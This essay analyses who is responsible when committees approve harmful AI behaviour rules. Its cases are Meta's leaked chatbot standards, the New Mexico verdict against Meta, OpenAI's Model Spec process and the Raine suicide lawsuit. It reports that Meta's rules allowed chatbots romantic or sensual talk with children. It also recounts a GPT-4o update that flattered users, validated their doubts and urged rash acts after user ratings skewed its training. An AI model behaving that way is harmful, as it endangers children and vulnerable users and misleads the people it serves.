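# Who is responsible when a committee approves harmful AI behaviour rules

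## How AI behaviour rules are approved and why blame is hard to place

Companies that develop AI models write behaviour rules, which set out what a model should, may and must not do. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Meta's internal Content Risk Standards became notorious in 2025 for allowing chatbots to engage children in romantic talk. Behaviour rules deal with subjects from bomb-making to tone of voice, and no single profession covers them all. Companies therefore tend to use cross-functional approval, in which people from several departments, such as legal, policy, engineering and safety, approve one document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in mind, so having many reviewers improves the rules.

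That is a good reason for having many approvers, but it also means that when an approved rule permits harm, each approver can truthfully say they saw only a part. Political theorists and lawyers studied this problem in governments and industrial firms for decades before AI companies faced it.

### From the written rule to the harmful answer

Suppose a developer's rules allow its chatbot to write strict diet plans on request. The people who approved the rules were thinking of amateur boxers. Months later, the chatbot gives a sixteen-year-old with an eating disorder a plan of 600 calories a day. Several steps separate the approval from the plan, and different people control each step.

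The written rule is usually a short text with a few sample answers, some acceptable and some not. OpenAI lets users and outside developers override its defaults but not its hard rules. The company calls its rules document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how the company produces it.

Staff then turn the rule into guidance for the people or programs that judge sample answers. Raters need to know whether 1,000 calories a day counts as strict or as dangerous, and the word "strict" does not settle it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's rules, and it shows how much interpretation this takes. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, each with a note for the grading model on what compliance means in that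 case. They found that the notes made the grades more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough.

A rule's wording can also mislead whoever applies it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge answers against a Model Spec passage on imminent harm that asks for a disclaimer and generic safety advice. The models marked answers that explained how to perform CPR as non-compliant, although CPR would have prevented the harm. A drafter, an approver and a rater can each read the same sentence in good faith and interpret it differently.

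Next, engineers train the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The company then adds filters, which are separate programs that block or flag certain requests and answers, and product settings such as standing instructions, memory of earlier chats and protections for minors. The user supplies the question, perhaps along with a false age. A fault at any of these steps could have produced the diet plan, and a safeguard at almost any of them could have stopped it. Sometimes different companies handle different steps. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, third parties often build the tools that AI agents use, and these toolmakers fall outside the Act's main categories, so nobody involved has a complete view of the risks.

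Approving a general permission therefore differs from committing a particular act. The people who approved the diet rule did not write to the girl or know she existed. But they made a whole class of answers acceptable, which nobody later in the process could do. A rater who gave a harsh plan a high score was doing the job correctly, and an engineer who saw one in testing had no reason to report a fault. The permission also applied to every user who asked, so a small misjudgement in the text could recur thousands of times.

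A model may also break its rules, and OpenAI gives four reasons why. Training can lag behind the text, which the company writes up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then break the rules in a new situation. In Guo and Wolfe's March 2026 results, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, complied with the rules in 72% of the test conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by how much each request matters or how often it comes up in real use.

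Ahmed and colleagues, working outside the companies, tested how well models followed their developers' rules, using each developer's own model to judge its answers. Anthropic's models from early 2025 or earlier scored about 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, though the Google figure is based on rules from a 2022 research system. The CPR case suggests that some of the failures come from the wording of the rules rather than from the model.

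An inquiry into the diet plan would therefore have to ask first whether the rule allowed it. If it did, the approvers would have to explain why they approved the rule. If the model broke the rule, the inquiry would turn to the people who trained and tested the model, and to whoever released it knowing how often it failed. Many cases will be unclear because the rule is vague enough to support either reading.

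### Forms of group approval

What an approver contributes depends on how the group decides. Four forms are common, and real processes often mix them.

Suppose nine reviewers pass the diet rule by majority vote, seven to two. No vote was pivotal, meaning no single reviewer could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the vote had been five to four, each of the five votes in favour would have been pivotal.

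Under a sign-off procedure, every department must approve a rule, so any one of them can block it. Either the legal or the safety department could have stopped the diet rule on its own. Because every signature was necessary, individual responsibility should be easy to assign, but departments may interpret their own signatures narrowly. The lawyer may sign only to confirm that the rule is lawful, and the engineer only to confirm that the model can follow it, so perhaps nobody confirmed that it was safe for a teenager.

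A company can instead consult the departments and leave the decision to one person. This named decision-maker must answer for the decision, whoever advised on it. The advisers answer for whether their advice was honest, complete and given in time to affect the decision.

In approval by silence, a draft circulates and takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline, such as Friday. Nine people may have received the diet rule and three may have opened it. Each of them could have objected, but it is hard to show afterwards that any of them decided anything.

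### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for a government's decisions to any one official, because many officials contribute to them in many different ways. He called this the problem of many hands. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2006) added that the passage of time makes responsibility harder still to assign. Members of a committee inherit old rules, contribute a few of their own and often leave before anyone learns how those worked out. What an organisation does is therefore often, in his words, the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". AI behaviour rules are prone to this because developers revise them often.

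In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about AI in particular. Earlier researchers had treated many hands as one of four obstacles to accountability, alongside blaming software bugs, scapegoating, and owners who take the benefits but deny responsibility for the harms. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until somebody changes them. Their example is an incident involving OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent whose operator nobody could identify. A rules committee is an easier case because its members are identifiable employees, although outsiders have no account of what each of them did.

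Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings, and a person can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another. For example, a personnel assistant might accidentally email a spreadsheet of salaries to the entire staff instead of the personnel team. The two mailing lists have almost identical names, and the IT manager had ignored three complaints about them.

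- The assistant made a causal contribution: without that click, the email would not have gone out.
- The head of personnel was on holiday, but she has to explain the leak to the board. That is answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, whether or not blame follows.
- Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for what one did or failed to do, given what one knew and could have done. Most of it belongs to the IT manager.
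- If a court orders compensation, the company pays. Liability is this kind of exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate.

Bovens's definition of accountability makes answerability fairly demanding. Someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the person may face consequences. Without possible consequences, he argues, there is only a non-committal provision of information. By this standard, a developer that publishes its behaviour rules has made itself easier to question but has not yet answered to anyone. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that the people who must answer for a failure should be those who helped to bring it about. In the office, the people who had to answer for the failure were not the ones who had helped to cause it.

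### When an individual is to blame

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Under the ordinary test of causation, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. A person whose act meets this test is one cause among many, and calling them an important cause also requires a judgement about what we expect from someone in their position. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of managers and workers on the rig. If those failures were a dereliction of duty, the executive may still be among the most important causes.

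The test is hard to apply to a committee, because any member can say that the rule would have passed anyway. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He replies that if it clears one member because the others would have acted, it clears each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore borrows an amendment from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. A natural way to apply this to the seven-to-two vote is to set aside two surplus votes in favour, so that each of the remaining five was necessary. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, goes further and denies that moral responsibility requires causation.

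Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. On Thompson's view, the approvers of the diet rule are not excused if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, even if they did not foresee this girl or her question. It is easy to foresee that people with eating disorders will ask a chatbot for strict diets. An engineer who left the medical question to the safety team has a better excuse than the safety team does, but a much weaker one if she knew that nobody on that team had read the draft.

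Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we judge it by the alternatives he realistically had. A reviewer may have had no power to move a launch date, but she could perhaps have asked for an age limit or put an objection in writing.

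Knowledge and freedom come in degrees, and so does responsibility. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that we can call one official more responsible than another without implying that each owes compensation in proportion, as they sometimes would under the law.

How easily responsible individuals can be identified depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Thompson observes that there may be no individual who caused the environmental harm of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but that a search for those who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well is more likely to find people. The same goes for behaviour rules. "A chatbot harmed a teenager" points to no one in particular, whereas "the March draft dropped the age limit on diet plans, and the safety reviewer did not ask why" points to the drafter and the reviewer.

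Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has given every individual their due share of blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm. That is one reason he also wants particular people to answer for how an organisation's decision process is built and monitored, which he calls design responsibility.

### Four places to put responsibility

A court, regulator or parliament that wants an explanation still has to decide whom to ask. Bovens describes four strategies for this. He applies them to public bodies, but they come from his book on complex organisations in general, *The Quest for Responsibility*, and fit companies just as well.

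Corporate accountability treats the organisation as a single actor. A regulator can fine the developer for the diet rule without working out which employee met which condition of responsibility. Thompson accepts that such penalties are necessary, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that blames or excuses all its members alike and because individuals bear many of the consequences anyway.

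Under hierarchical accountability, which Bovens labels "one for all", the chief executive takes the blame publicly and can then question subordinates, who in turn question theirs. This is simple and gives outsiders one person to face. But the chief executive may never have seen the diet rule. Thompson also notes that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer little for it, at least in politics, and that the search for others responsible often stops there.

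Under collective accountability, or "all for one", a forum may hold any member of an organisation personally accountable for everything the organisation did. Bovens finds this hard to square with ordinary moral intuitions. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it makes a substantial difference whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the finance head who condoned them or a statistician who merely processed data. He does allow collective accountability for small collegiate bodies. A committee of nine reviewers is rather like such a body, so the approach is more plausible there than in a company of thousands. It would still treat the two reviewers who voted against the diet rule the same as the seven who voted for it.

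Individual accountability, "each for himself", judges people by what they contributed, not by their rank. Bovens considers it morally far more adequate than the hierarchical and collective strategies for imposing sanctions, and he cites disciplinary tribunals that try to establish exactly how a doctor performed. It also requires the most evidence. A medical tribunal can usually consult the patient's file. The equivalent for a behaviour rule is a decision record, which shows who decided what, when and on what information, and who objected. If a company treats silence as approval, an investigator may find only a list of the people who were sent the rule.

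## Meta's chatbot rules on romantic talk with children

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept a record of approval for its chatbot rules, but the public knows only the departments and one job title listed in it. Since the rules leaked in August 2025, senators have asked who approved them, and a lawsuit in New Mexico has revealed internal messages. The public now knows much about how the company handled romance between chatbots and minors, but not the name of anyone who approved the rules.

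### What the standards allowed

Meta's staff and contractors used "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. Reuters obtained a copy, and its report appeared in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

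One passage in Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules accepted sample answers that praised a child's looks, including one addressed to an eight-year-old, but did not accept describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also invent a story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue, and it could argue that one race was less intelligent than another, despite a general ban on hate speech. It could not encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. According to a note in the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

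Given that note, reviewers who signed were apparently marking the outer limit of what a chatbot might say. Someone who disliked the romantic passage could still have signed, thinking it described a rare answer that nobody would aim for. But the people who rated and trained the model worked from the same document, and for them an answer just inside the limit was correct.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. Meta removed the passages after Reuters sent its questions. Stone said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change the other passages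 Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the revised document. The unchanged provisions included those on false information and on romantic role play with adults, according to a companion Reuters story published by RNZ (2025).

If Stone's account is right, Meta's policy prohibited this behaviour but its working guidance permitted it. In that case, either none of the approvers compared the guidance with the policy, or one of them did and approved the guidance despite the contradiction.

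### The senators' questions

Politicians had written to Meta about romantic chatbots before the leak. In April 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about press reports of them. According to MLex's *US Senators Blackburn, Blumenthal question Zuckerberg on AI chatbots* (2025), they criticised a decision to loosen the content guidelines to allow "romantic role-play", even with user-made bots portraying minors. State attorneys general also sent a letter in May. The copy released by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) quotes a Meta employee who had reportedly warned against testing such capabilities on young people whose brains were still developing.

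The letters became more specific once the document was public. The day after the Reuters report, Senator Hawley (2025), who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, announced an investigation. He wanted to learn who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. He demanded every draft, marked-up version and final text of the standards by 19 September, and any material on the risks that had gone to senior leaders. He also asked for documents establishing a "decision trail" of who decided, when and why, but only for the removal or revision of passages. Meta could have met that request in full by naming whoever deleted the romantic passage in August, without identifying anyone who had approved it.

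Four days later, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), including Hawley, asked more directly what review Meta's first set of chatbot policies for under-18s had gone through, and which "individuals or teams" had to sign off. That wording meant Meta could have answered fully by listing teams, without naming any individuals, and Reuters had already published such a list.

In September, Senator Markey (2025) asked how Meta had produced, approved and used the document, how examples came to be added to it, and who approved each addition. The question about examples may be the most useful in any of the letters, because a department can approve a general rule and never see the sample answers added later, although raters will probably learn more from the samples than from the rule. Markey also found it odd that a company that purportedly bars children from its platforms had written so many examples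 of chatbots talking to them.

Ten days after Markey's letter, Hawley sent Meta a second request (2025). Parents had just told his subcommittee about children whom chatbots had encouraged to harm themselves, and he asked for safety research, records of incidents, and details of design features meant to hold users' attention. He also asked Meta to identify the people and departments behind any decision to suppress or delay research on children, but he did not raise the approval of the standards again.

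A Meta spokesperson told Chalfant (2025), in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, that the company did not allow chatbots to share content that sexualises children and that it had removed "erroneous" notes added to the underlying policy document. No fuller answer to the senators seems to be public. The word "added" could mean that somebody inserted the passages after the departments had approved an earlier text, but it could equally describe the normal drafting of a long document.

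### Staff objections and a "Mark decision"

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, his office obtained internal emails and messages about chatbots. A court filing made them public in January 2026. Reuters described them in a report that DZRH News published as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

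The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing AI companions, chatbots that play a character and keep a user company. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would give adults romantic companions presented as under 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it, because it sexualised minors. Both were writing about adults talking to a bot presented as a child, which is a different problem from a child talking to a romantic bot.

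In February, an employee whose name is redacted passed on Zuckerberg's reported view that companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point.

A summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, records that the chief executive wanted to present the subject in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", and that adults should be free to have racier conversations. Reuters does not report what the proposal was, so it is hard to tell how much of it he wanted to relax, or whether he wanted to relax any of the rules for teenagers.

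In messages from March, two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One recalled having "pushed hard" for a setting that would let parents turn generative AI off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also had doubts about sexualised companions. He feared that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual interactions, and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

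The state argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the attorney general was cherry-picking. He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 AIs for romance. In posts quoted in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he accused Reuters of running a headline that its own story contradicted.

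Stone has a point about explicit talk and underage characters, but his reported reply does not address the parental controls or romantic conversations that are not explicit. The evidence on the controls is thin, however. The documents cited in the filing include no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote. The account of the "Mark decision" is third-hand, from an employee who told another what the leaders of the AI group had said about Zuckerberg. Those leaders may have accurately reported a clear instruction, or stretched a general remark to end an argument with the safety staff.

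These messages are about which companions Meta would offer, to whom, and with what controls. Approving the Content Risk Standards was a separate decision, possibly made by other people at another time. The press reports do not say that Zuckerberg, Sinha, Davis or Clegg read or approved the standards. They also give no date for the approval, so the staff's objections may have come before or after it. In January 2026, shortly before the filing became public, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions altogether until it had built a new version. This reversed the decision on access but did not reveal who had approved the rules.

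### The verdict and the order

The New Mexico case went to trial in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by failing to represent the risks of its platforms accurately to young people. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Meta told PYMNTS that it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

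Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury and ruled in August. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, 2026) held that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Meta had suggested a comparison with a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the court could order. The judge adopted it, treating the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*) explains that the jury's sum punishes past misconduct, while the fund is more like paying for an environmental clean-up.

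Neither sum is a penalty for the Content Risk Standards. Torrez filed the suit before Meta released its companions, and it mainly concerned Facebook and Instagram. Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with chatbots. One summarises an expert's testimony that adults and adolescents can misuse them to create sexualised interactions. In the other three, Biedscheid observes that Meta spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" when they did not use chatbots as instructed. He found harmful use of the chatbots foreseeable and to be expected. He then ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors.

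The judge thus treated romantic talk with chatbots mainly as a result of users misusing the product. The leaked standards had listed such talk as acceptable, so a teenager would not have needed to bypass any restrictions. The judgment does not mention the standards or the people who approved them.

Meta was the only defendant, and every payment and duty in the order falls on the company. For five years, it must send written compliance reports to the court and the state twice a year, and either side can ask for a hearing on them. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because he found the proposed task too vague. Under the order, Meta must always have one identifiable person in place, but only as a contact for the state's investigators of internet crimes against children.

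By Bovens's definition, this comes close to real accountability for Meta as a company, but it changes nothing for the people who approved the rules. The senators asked who they were and have had no public answer. The court could obtain evidence and impose penalties, but the approvers' identity was never part of its case. It did not need to find a culprit inside the company. Courts also had to work out this feature of corporate responsibility after industrial disasters.

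Judge Biedscheid did have to consider how several parties can share responsibility for a harm, although those parties were companies. Meta argued that other platforms, and many other parts of teenagers' lives, also damage their mental health. Biedscheid answered that Meta was liable as long as it was a substantial factor, even if it was not the only cause. He accounted for the other companies by reducing the amount Meta had to pay, partly to reflect its market share. One could likewise judge each of nine approvers less severely without clearing any of them.

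Meta said it would appeal this ruling too. In a statement reported by GDN Online, it said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers. Torrez told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years". If Meta posts a bond, the order's five-year period pauses during an appeal. As PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports, the new measures would protect only children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

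### How the passage may have passed

Meta says the romantic passages were an error. Reviewers could easily have missed a few lines in 200 pages, especially if each read only the part on their own subject. If somebody added the lines after the departments had approved the text, the approvers have a good defence. The inquiry would then focus on whoever allowed the document to change without a fresh approval. The drafts that Hawley demanded would show when the lines first appeared.

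It is harder to believe that nobody at Meta noticed the passages. Whoever wrote them sorted sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones and set a threshold at age 13, so that person at least had thought about where the limit should be. Senior safety staff were arguing about romance and minors in January 2024. In April 2025 two senators told Zuckerberg that Meta's guidelines were too loose on romantic role play, which was a good reason to reread them, but the passages stayed until Reuters asked about them in August. This doesn't prove that any particular approver read the passages, but it weakens a plea of ignorance, because on Thompson's account negligent ignorance is no excuse. A reviewer who signed 200 pages without reading them would have to justify doing so.

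Perhaps the departments did read the passage and together judged it tolerable. The document's own account of its approval fits this, as do its carefully drawn limits. Meta's policy staff had long experience of deciding what users may post, and a company can reasonably tolerate a great deal of speech that it would never produce itself. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Reuters interviewed for the story in Global News, pointed out that a chatbot's answers are different because the company generates them. Reviewers used to content moderation may have asked how much to tolerate when they should have asked what Meta wanted to say to a child.

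But this is speculation, and the public evidence for a joint judgement is little more than the word "approved". That word could describe anything from a process in which everyone who signed could have vetoed the rules to one in which nobody responded before a deadline. If nobody responded, there may have been no judgement to share.

There is more evidence of deference to the chief executive, but it mostly concerns other decisions. According to the summary of the February meeting, Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions than his staff had proposed. Current and former employees told Reuters, in the story that RNZ carried, that the chatbot policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, and that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for rolling out companions too cautiously. People who write and review rules in such a company can guess which drafts will be welcome. The limits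 attributed to Zuckerberg also would not have ruled out the passage, since he reportedly wanted to keep "explicit" conversations away from younger teenagers and the standards permitted "romantic or sensual" ones.

That shows only that the passage fit what his staff believed he wanted. No public evidence shows that he ordered it or knew of it, or that any approver signed because of him. If some did, that would excuse them only in part. Like Thompson's sea captain, an approver under pressure still had options, which probably included asking for the instruction in writing. Staff who had argued against a proposal and lost would have a stronger defence, although it is disputed whether an overruled objector still shares responsibility. The filing shows people objecting to companions and pressing for parental controls, but it does not show anyone objecting to the written standards.

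### What an ethicist's signature changes

The fourth possibility is that the other approvers relied on the chief ethicist. Markey was the only one of the senators to mention the ethicist's reported approval, which he called shocking. His reaction is understandable, because lawyers and engineers can say that they approved the document only on legal or technical grounds, while an ethicist's approval suggests that somebody asked whether the rule was right.

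The ethicist who signed bears more responsibility than the others who did, provided he or she saw the passage. Thompson's test for an important cause includes what we expect of someone in that position, and we expect an ethicist to catch a rule like this one, even if everyone else is thinking about launch dates. The ethicist's signature also makes it harder for the company to say that nobody had thought of the moral question, since it employed someone to raise such questions and sent that person the document.

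An ethicist's approval can reduce the other committee members' responsibility on questions they could not judge for themselves. Suppose a draft rule lets a chatbot imitate a user's dead mother. A lawyer may not know whether this comforts the bereaved or prolongs their grief, while the ethicist has studied the question and thinks the rule acceptable with some safeguards. The lawyer can reasonably defer if she knows that the ethicist examined that rule and she has no particular reason to doubt the ethicist's conclusion. But if she signed before the ethicist did, she cannot have relied on the ethicist's approval, though she may have expected it.

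Lawyers and engineers who read the passage on romantic talk with children needed no training in ethics to see what was wrong with it, so they did not need the ethicist's expertise to judge it. At most, the ethicist's approval could have made them doubt their own reaction. People do give way to confident specialists, but that mitigates their blame only a little. Approvers who never read the passage could say that they had left such questions to the ethicist, but they would then need to show that the ethicist had agreed to check all 200 pages, or at least the parts about minors.

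Reviewers can also each assume that someone else has done the checking. The ethicist may have assumed that child-safety specialists had checked the passages on minors, while the lawyers assumed that the ethicist had. If nobody had checked them, each added signature would still have made the document look better reviewed. The ethicist's share of the blame would not reduce anyone else's, since they would all have made the same mistake.

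It is unknown whether anything like this happened at Meta. The reports do not cover what the company asked its ethicist to review, whether the ethicist could block the document, or whether any colleague was reassured by the signature. The ethicist may even have objected to the romantic passage and approved the rest. A line in the decision record stating which pages the ethicist had reviewed, and when, would settle much of this.

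## OpenAI's Model Spec and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI, unlike Meta, publishes its behaviour rules and has outlined how it approves them. Anyone at the company may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and many more have given their views, including staff in product, communications and global affairs. OpenAI said in March 2026 that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" then approves the final updates. The company does not name these people or say whether any one of them can block a change.

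### Many advisers and many approvers

OpenAI's reason for involving so many people is that nobody can grasp the whole subject alone, which is a good argument for consulting widely. A lawyer may notice that a rule on medical advice would be illegal in some countries, and an engineer may know that the model cannot tell a nurse from someone pretending to be one. But a named decision-maker could gather this knowledge before deciding, then explain whom she had asked and why she chose as she did.

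Joint approval puts a safety specialist in a much stronger position than consultation does, because a decision-maker can ignore advisers but has to persuade anyone whose signature is required. The disadvantage is that an outsider with a question about a bad rule has nobody in particular to ask, and each approver can pass the question on to another.

OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible, especially once staff write down the trade-offs precisely enough to see where they disagree. If everyone agrees, it matters less who made the final decision, since any of them could defend the rule. But OpenAI does not explain who settles the remaining disputes, which probably concern the hardest rules, where an outsider would most want to know who decided.

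Approvers may also decide less than their role suggests. OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation", in which staff turn existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler and more consistent text. Someone who approves a rule on self-harm may therefore be confirming only that it accurately summarises a policy another team had already settled. An inquiry would then have to trace the decision back to that team.

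### The April 2025 update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model people used daily in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes how this happened.

In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers by combining several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI made changes to memory, used fresher data and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because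 users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before launch, the new version went through several kinds of review.

- In offline evaluations, staff tested it on standard sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
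- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.

No test at this stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch review. The expert testers did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

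OpenAI therefore had to weigh good figures against a vague unease. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" because the users who had tried it responded well, and added that this was "the wrong call". The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

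OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch and to weigh testers' impressions as well as metrics. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. The company also planned a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates. The promise of explicit approval suggests that a model's general behaviour could previously reach the public without anyone formally approving it. But OpenAI did not say who would give this approval.

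OpenAI candidly describes what went wrong, but it refers to everyone involved as "we" and lists only "OpenAI" as the author. The account would fit one product manager overruling the testers, a meeting that voted, or a launch that went ahead because nobody with the power to stop it did so. It is also unclear whether the uneasy testers had a chance to argue their case. The company accepts that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret users' feedback correctly. This is corporate accountability in Bovens's sense, and OpenAI offered it voluntarily, but it doesn't show how the people involved should share the blame.

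### A good rule and a bad release

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, so whoever approved that rule bears little responsibility. The people who approved the release bear more, because they went ahead despite a warning. They can fairly say the warning was weak, because testers told them the model felt odd but did not predict that it would encourage an angry user to do something rash.

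Their ignorance resulted partly from how OpenAI had set up the review. Somebody had decided which tests a model must pass, and those tests did not cover sycophancy, although staff knew of the risk. Thompson's idea of design responsibility applies here. It places responsibility on whoever built the launch process, who may not have attended the meeting about this update.

The people who chose the training signals also share responsibility. A rule against flattery influences a model only as much as the scoring rewards following it. When OpenAI added users' ratings to the scoring, it gave more weight to what users liked without changing the Model Spec. The company does not mention consulting the people who approved the Spec. If they were not told, they had approved a rule whose practical effect others could change without their knowledge. The engineers who added the ratings have some excuse too,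 because their change had looked harmless until OpenAI combined it with the others.

When a model's behaviour conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug, which it may resolve by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was badly worded, but it also permits behaviour that was previously a breach. Anyone who approves the new wording becomes responsible for that permission, even if the model was already behaving that way.

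### The self-harm rules in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so he was using an earlier version of GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their amended complaint in October, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), accused the company of deliberately weakening its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI's rules were public, so readers can compare most of the complaint's allegations with the text.

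The lawyers begin with guidelines from July 2022 for the people preparing training examples. Under these guidelines, the assistant should refuse certain kinds of content, including self-harm, with words such as "I can't answer that". The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels pointless is not obviously asking for such content, though a cautious trainer might have had the assistant refuse him as well.

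OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o. On mental health, it asked the assistant to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers quote this accurately, and it is a real change from telling the assistant to refuse. But *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) points out that the same version said the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

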